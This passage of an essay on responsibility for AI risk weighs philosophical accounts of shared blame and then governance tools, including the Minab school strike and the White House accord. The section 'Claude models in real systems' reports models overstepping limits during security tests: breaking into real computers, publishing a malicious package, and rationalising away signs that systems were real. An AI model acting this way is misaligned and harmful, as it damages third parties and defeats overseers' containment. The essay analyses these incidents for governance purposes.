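The charge fits Amodei's January essay better than Coxon's posts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his description of a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei also wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without saying who was handing it over, although his own company is one of them. He called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he also said that disaster was not inevitable, Semafor reported. He was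 a determinist about the technology, as Bostrom is in much of his work, but not a fatalist about the outcome.

Eight months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown. His earlier claim had been a forecast of what companies and governments would accept, and it changed when his view of the danger changed. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" and said that the size of the risk depended on the people who build and govern it. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who doesn't want a halt has less reason to look hard for ways to achieve it, so his judgement that it is infeasible needs support from people who would welcome one.

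### Interests and truth

Critics disagree about how the warnings serve the industry. O'Sullivan thinks they serve to justify enormous investment and light regulation. Other critics, cited by Axios, say the companies want regulation because it would favour the dominant firms. A company might want light rules in one area and heavy ones in another, but if both requests count as proof of self-interest, no request could count against the theory.

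The financial evidence is mixed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell after the warnings, which counts against the idea that executives were trying to raise their value.

As with the story of a race with China, a financial motive wouldn't make the warnings false, but it is a reason to check them with people who have nothing to gain. The experiments on readers found little evidence that such warnings distract people from present harms.

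Some speakers also made it easier to see who was responsible. Coxon named two employers and said what was wrong at each. Newport responded to the posts by Anthropic's staff with an article whose title accused the company of threatening to kill billions of people. The staff had threatened nobody, but Newport plainly did not see the company's decisions as inevitable.

### If we don't build it, someone else will

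Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thought the exchange revealed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because each company believes that stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. This defence holds only if someone else would build a similar system about as soon and at least as dangerously. If a rival would need two more years, a company that refuses to build the system delays it by two years. And if the company's own progress is making the rival hurry, the company can't treat the rival's speed as independent of its own actions.

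Suppose each actor is right that it could not have prevented the harm alone. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each still takes a hundred beans in total, and the villagers go just as hungry, but because no villager can notice the loss of one bean, each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody. Glover concluded that when a harm builds up in this way, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

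Glover limited the principle to harms that accumulate. An election is different because one more vote for a candidate who is already winning adds nothing, so a vote's importance depends on its chance of being decisive. The loss of control that Coxon fears is more like an election because it either happens or it doesn't. A researcher's contribution is therefore better measured by how much it changes the probability of that loss.

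He treated the excuse "someone else will do it" as a separate argument and judged it by its consequences. He thought people use it too readily because they overlook side effects, such as how one person's refusal influences others. Coxon's resignation is an extreme example. Anthropic could hire another researcher to replace him, but his first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count.

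Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), closely resembles Glover's case of the bandits. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

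Another of Parfit's examples fits an arms race better. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answered that they killed him together, and that the responsible group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group includes both shooters but not a bystander, because her choice made no difference to the shooting.

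On this view, companies racing towards the same dangerous system can't excuse themselves by blaming each other. But Parfit's principle doesn't settle whether a company may join to make the outcome safer. Someone who took a job among the torturers to disconnect some of the buttons would belong to the group, but might well have done the right thing.

Amodei says that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, because rivals adopt its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field.

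Whether a careful newcomer makes the world safer depends on how much its example lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much the added competition raises it. Suppose that rivals alone would run a 20 per cent risk, and that the newcomer's example cuts this by a quarter, to 15 per cent. If the extra competition then raises the risk by a fifth, to 18 per cent, the newcomer has still done good. If competition raises it by a half, to 22.5 per cent, the world would have been safer without the newcomer. In this example, the newcomer helps only if the increase is less than a third. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so neither the company nor its critics can show whether it has made the world safer.

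### Many hands

Even when a company has clearly done wrong, it can be hard to say who in it is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that each can blame someone else. Thompson rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that ignores subordinates who knew what was happening and helped. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no individual is held responsible.

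He proposed to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. He didn't accept that an official who did the job is innocent just because someone else would have done it.

By these standards, public warnings make it harder for insiders to avoid blame. An executive who has said a product might cause human extinction can't later plead ignorance. Hubinger's post is evidence about what Anthropic knew in September 2026, and Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Such statements would be damaging evidence in an inquiry. The critics say that they shield the industry, which might be true in politics.

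Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, wrote about harms that occur even when nobody has broken a rule. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she imagined Sandy, a single mother whose landlord is selling the building she lives in. Sandy can't afford a flat near her job, or the deposit on the one she finds further away. Her landlord, the letting agents and the other tenants have all behaved lawfully, and some have been kind, but she may still become homeless.

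Young thought that the usual idea of responsibility, which she called the liability model, fails here. It assigns responsibility to a culprit whose wrongful act caused the harm, and it tends to clear everyone else. For structural injustice, she proposed a social connection model, in which people who contribute to an unjust process through their ordinary actions share a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns future action rather than blame for past harm, and people can fulfill it only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on their power to influence the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their access to groups that can act together.

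Young didn't want to abolish liability, and the AI race shows why. Sandy's landlord couldn't have foreseen how the housing market would affect her, whereas the leaders of AI companies have described the danger in detail. Calling their situation structural and saying everyone shares the responsibility would let them off too lightly.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised another difficulty in her foreword to the book. If people have a duty to organise and don't, that failure is eventually in the past, and it is hard to see why nobody may blame them for it. Her objection seems right. A chief executive who said in 2026 that the industry needed a common limit, and did nothing to obtain one, would deserve blame in 2028 for those two years of inaction.

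### A short list of organisations

In *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 article for BBC Future, Luke Kemp took almost the opposite approach to Young's. Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, attributed catastrophic risk to a small set of identifiable organisations rather than to humanity or technology in general.

Kemp's claim is strongest for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and the United States and Russia own almost 90 per cent of the warheads. If those two governments disarmed, the worst possible nuclear war would be far smaller, and no other group of people could achieve this.

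The Carbon Majors report of 2017 traced 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to a hundred fossil fuel producers. But about nine-tenths of those companies' emissions came from customers who burned the fuel, and some of the producers are state-owned companies that supply whole countries. If one producer closed, others would sell more unless demand also fell. The report accurately shows who extracted the fuel, but it doesn't show how much warming any one company could have prevented by stopping.

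AI falls somewhere in between. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they decide what to build and when to release it. Amodei, however, describes "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Both descriptions may be correct, because more companies might be able to replace the few now at the frontier, and their number could grow as the methods become cheaper. Kemp's claim would then be right about who is creating the danger now, but less reliable about who could end it.

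An agreement is easier to reach when few organisations are involved. If every company must trust every other, five companies have ten relationships between them, and a hundred have 4,950. Identifying the organisations therefore helps in designing a structural remedy as well as in assigning blame.

### The engineer, the chief executive, the investor and the voter

Causal leverage, blame and the duty to organise are easy to confuse. Causal leverage is how much the outcome would change if a person acted differently. Blame depends on what the person did, what they knew and what choice they had. The duty to organise concerns what they should now do with others. Someone can have little leverage and still deserve blame, as each of Parfit's shooters does, or have a duty to organise without having done anything wrong.

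| | Do they belong to a group that together creates the danger? (Glover, Parfit) | What do they answer for? (Thompson) | What should they do with others? (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes, if their work makes dangerous systems more capable | Their own work, given what they knew | Bargain with the employer alongside colleagues |
| Chief executive | Yes | The company's main decisions | Seek binding limits on all companies |
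| Investor | Yes, if they supply new money | The terms on which they supplied it | Press for conditions with other shareholders |
| Voter | Usually not | Very little | Campaign for laws and treaties |

One researcher's labour gives her little leverage. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and needs six months to replace one who leaves. If one resigns, the company loses one two-thousandth of six months' research, or about two hours. If 500 left together, it would lose more than six weeks even if the effects simply added up, and probably much more, because it couldn't replace so many at once.

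OpenAI's staff have already shown that they can use such power. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse unless he came back, and he did. O'Sullivan describes this as a victory for profit over the board's duty of oversight, but it is also evidence that engineers acting together can overturn a decision by the people who formally control the company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a July 2026 letter in which engineers and executives tried to use their influence for a different purpose. One of them wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

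Coxon spent three years making models more capable, and on Thompson's account he remains responsible for that work after resigning. His resignation does affect what he is responsible for from then on. An engineer who stays to work on safety may be able to do more good than one who leaves, but she should be able to say what she would refuse to do.

A chief executive has more leverage than one engineer because he can change what his own company does without waiting for anyone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported such a step in November. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a stricter test. He argued that if a company has the best model and says everyone should slow down, it ought to bar itself from using that model for its own research. Howard does not want a slowdown, so he is challenging those who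 do to be consistent. The company could still sell the model, but it would give up one of the advantages it says are dangerous.

No chief executive can force rival companies to slow down. An agreement among companies to do so might also break competition law, and Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk may deter even beneficial cooperation. The risk excuses companies for not signing an agreement, but not for failing to ask for a change in the law. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In an assurance game, such a promise is valuable if the company also helps build the means of verification. Otherwise, the condition will never be met and the promise commits the company to nothing.

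Investors differ in how much influence they have over AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. Millions of people therefore own small stakes in AI-linked companies through their pensions, often without having chosen to. If one of them sells her shares, someone else buys them and the company loses no money. By contrast, a firm that provides billions in new capital can set conditions. O'Sullivan describes how Microsoft, which had no formal control over OpenAI's board, influenced the outcome in 2023 by offering to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. A backer with that much influence over who runs a company could also have asked about its safety tests, and Thompson would hold it responsible if it didn't.

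Voters did not build the systems, and most have little chance of avoiding them. In a survey by Devlin's institute, 70 per cent of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible to keep AI out of their lives. This limits the consumer power she recommends, since people can't boycott software that their employer or hospital uses. For the same reason, it is unfair to blame users for the race just because they use its products.

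Voters have an interest in the outcome and can collectively influence government, the one institution that can restrain every company in a country at once. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports a poll of about 2,300 people, dated the day after Coxon resigned, in which 64 per cent thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions. Even if the true figure is much lower, people who hold that belief have a reason to join a party, a union or a campaign. A single vote rarely decides an election, and candidates may not offer a choice on AI unless organised groups demand one.

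## What the distinction changes in governance

A politician who wants to make AI safer has to decide whose choices to change, and that depends on what she thinks is causing the danger. If the cause is a race between careful companies, a law aimed at one reckless company will do little about it. A treaty might slow the race, but it won't compensate anybody whom a careless company has already hurt.

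### Matching tools to diagnoses

| Main source of the danger | Tools that fit | How they work | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor's choices | Liability, licences, duties on executives, protection for whistleblowers | The actor pays for the harm, or needs permission first | A rival does the same thing instead |
| Competition | Common rules, verified limits, treaties | Each actor can hold back without losing to the others | Somebody stays outside or cheats |
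| Exclusion of the public | Citizens' assemblies, disclosure, votes in parliament | People who bear the risk help to decide on it | Officials ignore the result, or foreign companies lie beyond its reach |

The rows overlap. Under liability law, for example, a court examines one company's conduct at a time, but the law can change the incentives that all companies face. Suppose a company gains $10 million by skipping a safety test and reaching the market first, and that an untested model has a 5 per cent chance of doing $400 million of damage. If the company must pay for the damage, skipping the test leads to an average of $20 million in damages, which is more than it gains, so it runs the test. If it is the only company liable, its rivals keep skipping tests and take its customers. If all the companies are liable, they all test, and none gains an advantage by skipping.

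Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Liability can discourage such disasters only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents with the same causes. That indirect effect is still useful. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Licensing acts earlier, since a regulator can refuse a licence before anybody is hurt.

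Protection for whistleblowers helps to enforce common limits as well as to catch individual wrongdoers. Western governments learned about the Soviet germ programme largely from defectors, and the best witness to a hidden training run may be someone who works on it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the federal bill of that name already does most of what such a law should. They warn that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test the most advanced models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law.

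Among tools for governing AI, those for public participation are the least developed. One model is Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018, made up mostly of ordinary people selected to reflect the population. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum. An assembly on superintelligence could settle what a country wants, and might make it politically safer for politicians to act on it. It couldn't bind a company abroad, so a country that wanted a halt would still need the tools in the second row.

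### Claude models in real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

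Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, had considered an earlier escape by OpenAI's models mainly a containment problem, and he drew the same lesson from these incidents.

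By September, Anthropic had withdrawn part of this account because it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide anything. Journalists still emphasised the mistake in the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* denied that a model had decided to break out. In *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Paganini (2026) traced all four incidents to the testing partner's error but also criticised the models' reasoning and the weak safeguards.

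Each diagnosis leads to a different repair. If the set-up failed, the repair is to seal the test environment, check the seal before every test, state the limits as instructions, and have a monitor stop any test that goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists these among the practices the company now asks of outside testers. Anthropic believes a proper seal would have prevented all four incidents.

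A seal would not have helped in a fifth case, because Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too, which is good evidence that the models needed repair as well. Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulation of the worst incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The company warns that these rates may not apply to ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

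The September assessment also describes how people at Anthropic chose which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. One had been trained on exercises meant to teach it to accept limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. The company doubted the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In its tests, the version without them behaved slightly worse, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

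A better-behaved model would not by itself fix how the company made that decision. Someone at the company, or a regulator, would need the power to insist on the safer version when the evidence is unclear and the other version is nicer to use. Licences and duties on executives are meant to create that power.

Competition may also have been to blame, but that is harder to establish. Anthropic doesn't claim that a rival's release forced it to act as it did. Still, users who prefer a more convenient model can usually find one elsewhere, which creates pressure like that which led Uber's engineers to switch off an emergency brake. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test the same summer, which suggests that the companies share a cause, though it might just be that they use similar methods. Anthropic cites the incidents as a reason for coordinated and verifiable limits on the pace of development.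 Such limits would give every company more time for safety work, but they wouldn't have closed the open connection.

These layers of protection are less independent than they look. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the seal fails in one test in 100 and the model then goes too far half the time, so harm follows in one test in 200. If a race to release rushes everyone, the seal might fail in four tests in 100, and a less carefully trained model might then go too far three times in four. Harm would then follow in six tests in 200. The rush has weakened both layers, and someone who investigated each failure separately could miss the shared cause.

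Most of what is known about the incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. The company has signed an agreement giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. METR doesn't seem to have published its findings as of early December.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

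The fullest account of the causes comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to American journalists. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays their accounts in Chinese. They said American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 American analysts noticed the change, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

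The military's Central Command, which ran the operation, used Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Palantir regarded checking the facts as the military's job.

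EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human being had made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, since an officer can approve a target that the software recommends.

Some headlines nevertheless gave AI the main role. Newsweek ran *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration, is a similar headline, but the article itself describes staffing cuts and the gutting of an office that protected civilians, along with the old intelligence. A reader who saw only the headline would not learn about the people who made those cuts. Critics say that stories about a coming apocalypse leave out the people responsible in the same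 way.

| Explanation | What it would repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommended a bad target | Make it flag old or conflicting information | It can't flag a note in a system it can't read |
| The intelligence was out of date | Connect the databases and recheck old targets | Officers may have no time to read the corrections |
| Officers trusted the software too much | Make a named officer check each target and answer for mistakes | The next officer has just as many targets to check |
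| The command had too few people for the work | Restore the staff and strike only as many targets as they can check | A government may drop the limit in wartime |

The last two rows matter most for rules about "human control". The same Newsweek article reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 40 officers had shared the checking and worked without a break, they would have had less than an hour per target on average. Punishing an officer who approved a strike on a school may be just, and may make other officers more careful, but it doesn't give them more time to check. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

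No one can properly judge any of these repairs while the inquiry is secret. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released them. Excluding the public is a practical obstacle here, because voters and legislators can't press for the right repair, or hold anyone to account, if the only detailed evidence reaches them through leaks.

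### Company promises and bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and board reviews are to follow in January.

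The Accord changes what six companies do to check their models. The commitments reported so far don't limit how powerful those models may be or how fast they may improve, so they hardly affect the race between developers. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. Companies that didn't sign, including every Chinese developer, can carry on as before. But the promised checks cost little compared with training a model, so a signatory loses little by keeping its word while others stay out.

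A greater weakness is that the companies hire their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the same arrangement among factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers used a structural remedy for what looks like individual dishonesty: they improved the audits mainly by changing who hired and paid the auditors.

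Even an honest auditor may be unable to show the public the evidence for its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible in a race, but it means that competition limits the outside verification that competitors would need to slow down safely.

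Two weeks before the Accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president, by contrast, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, however, said the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

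*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pace, since it would let a federal agency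 require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. It combines tools from the first two rows of the table.

These bills would change the choices of every company under American jurisdiction, so a company that held back wouldn't lose ground to an American rival. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies, a national law would reach most of the competitors. But if Chinese companies are racing too, a strict American limit might let them catch up.

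Time is another difficulty. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Those measures would begin in July 2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027. Only one Republican has backed the draft so far.

State laws could fill part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the original FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of such rules. The revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place. A single standard is simpler for companies, but a weak one stops citizens from getting more protection through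 their own state.

Smaller bills address particular obstacles to cooperation. One introduced in July would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, provided they do so solely to reduce security risks and give written notice first (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). It would remove much of the legal risk that Felstead thought might deter such agreements. Joining would be voluntary, however, so one company's refusal could still undermine the arrangement for the rest. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal agency to track the extent to which AI systems develop their own successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to the July letter on slowing the race, signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees.

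The companies also write their own proposals. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. A company that sincerely wants limits on everybody can still draft them to suit itself. Legislators therefore need advice from people who don't work for the companies, even when the companies ask for regulation.

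### Agreements between states

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), wrote that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported.

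The talks could change what each government expects of the other, and those expectations decide the outcome of an assurance game. An incident channel might do more to change them than the promise of guardrails, because officials could use it to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. Inspectors also cannot check compliance with a promise that has no written text. The two largest competitors could probably keep an agreement on advanced AI for some years even if Britain, France or the Gulf states stayed out, but hardly anything would be left of it if either of the two stayed out.

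Minab also shows how little the reported military promise to always keep people involved might change. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision, the strike would have complied with it. A useful rule would have to specify how recent the intelligence must be, how long an officer has to examine it and who checks the officer's work. Compliance with these requirements is harder to verify from abroad than the presence of a person at the controls, so they may have to come from each country's own law.

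The United Nations process is slower and includes more states. On 21 November 2026, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

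So far the decision changes what diplomats will do but doesn't require any army to give up a weapon. A binding treaty would restrict the states that joined it. If the United States and Russia stayed out, neighbours and rivals who feared their weapons would have a reason to stay out too, as Robert Work's remark about matching adversaries suggests. A treaty without them could still make such weapons harder to sell to smaller countries, and it would give campaigners and courts a definition of what is forbidden. It would do much less to limit their use in a war between great powers.

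### When individual remedies crowd out rules

Choosing the wrong row of the table may do harm as well as waste effort. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). In the i-frame, a social problem is the result of individuals' weaknesses, and the remedy is to help people choose better, for instance by printing calorie counts on menus. The s-frame focuses on the system of rules and incentives in which people choose, which taxes or regulation could change. Both researchers had worked on individual remedies, and they concluded that they and their colleagues had unintentionally helped to weaken support for systemic ones.

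"The i-frame and the s-frame" points out that companies with a stake in the existing system often promote the i-frame, which treats social problems as matters of individual behaviour. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. This directs people's attention to their own flights and boilers and away from a carbon tax that would change prices for everyone.

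The best evidence that one remedy displaces the other comes from six experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019. Fewer people supported a carbon tax when they also had the option of a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that people were hoping for a painless solution and that accurate information can prevent the displacement.

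Critics think the two frames are less opposed than this implies. Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudges, argues that governments can and often do use both. In *It's always both*, a reply to Chater and Loewenstein, Alex Madva, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly argue that rules change only when enough individuals vote, organise or write them, and that those individuals act differently once the rules have changed. This fits the argument about collective agency well. But a minister with one bill to pass must still choose which remedy to put in it, and Chater and Loewenstein are right that a cheap individual remedy will tempt her.

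For AI, the equivalent of the carbon footprint might be a course on using chatbots responsibly or an ethics code for engineers. Both could be useful, but neither would change the pressure on a company to release a model early. The Accord could have a similar effect if politicians treated it as a reason to delay legislation. So far it hasn't stopped them from proposing bills. Two of the three strongest appeared within about ten weeks of the signing, though proposing a bill is much easier than passing one.

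### Power claimed in humanity's name

Structural remedies carry the opposite danger, that a government strong enough to restrain everyone will restrain too much. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* shows how a diagnosis can lead to an argument for such a government. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would deliberately cause destruction.

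Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and three of them match familiar diagnoses. One is a technology so destructive and so easy to make that a single malicious person could use it to kill millions. His example is a world in which anybody could build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Another gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, even though none of them wants a war. A third gives a great many people an incentive to do something slightly harmful, as with a much worse version of global warming. (He adds a fourth, in which an invention turns out to be disastrous although its makers meant no harm.)

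The first kind leads to the harshest remedy. To use made-up numbers, if one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, whose recordings software would analyse for suspicious behaviour. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each year, it would flag eight million innocent people.

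He offers this as a thought experiment and accepts that such surveillance could help a tyrant. His reasoning also depends on there being an invention of this first kind, and nobody knows whether one exists. But a government that wanted the powers for other reasons might claim them before anyone knows.

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask what happens when governments promise to secure humanity itself. Describing an issue as a matter of security can take it out of ordinary politics and justify measures that people would otherwise reject. A threat to everyone's existence is the strongest possible claim of that sort. Because humanity has no elected representative, powerful states are likely to take that role and may present their own interests as everybody's. A list of hazards would leave out this form of response risk.

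The objection has force against secret or open-ended powers, but less against strong measures in general. Arms control treaties have restricted states for decades without placing their citizens under surveillance. Under the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act, a minister who can halt a model within hours could prevent a disaster, but could also use the power to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by making each order expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, and by requiring the minister to publish the reasons for it.

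How much surveillance AI would require depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. As long as training one takes an enormous data centre, inspectors need to watch only a few dozen sites and the companies that supply their chips. If smaller facilities become enough, as Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run, AI will start to resemble Bostrom's easily made bomb, and governments will have a stronger case for watching everyone. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have a reason to support limits on the few large developers now, while there is still time to build defences that don't depend on it.
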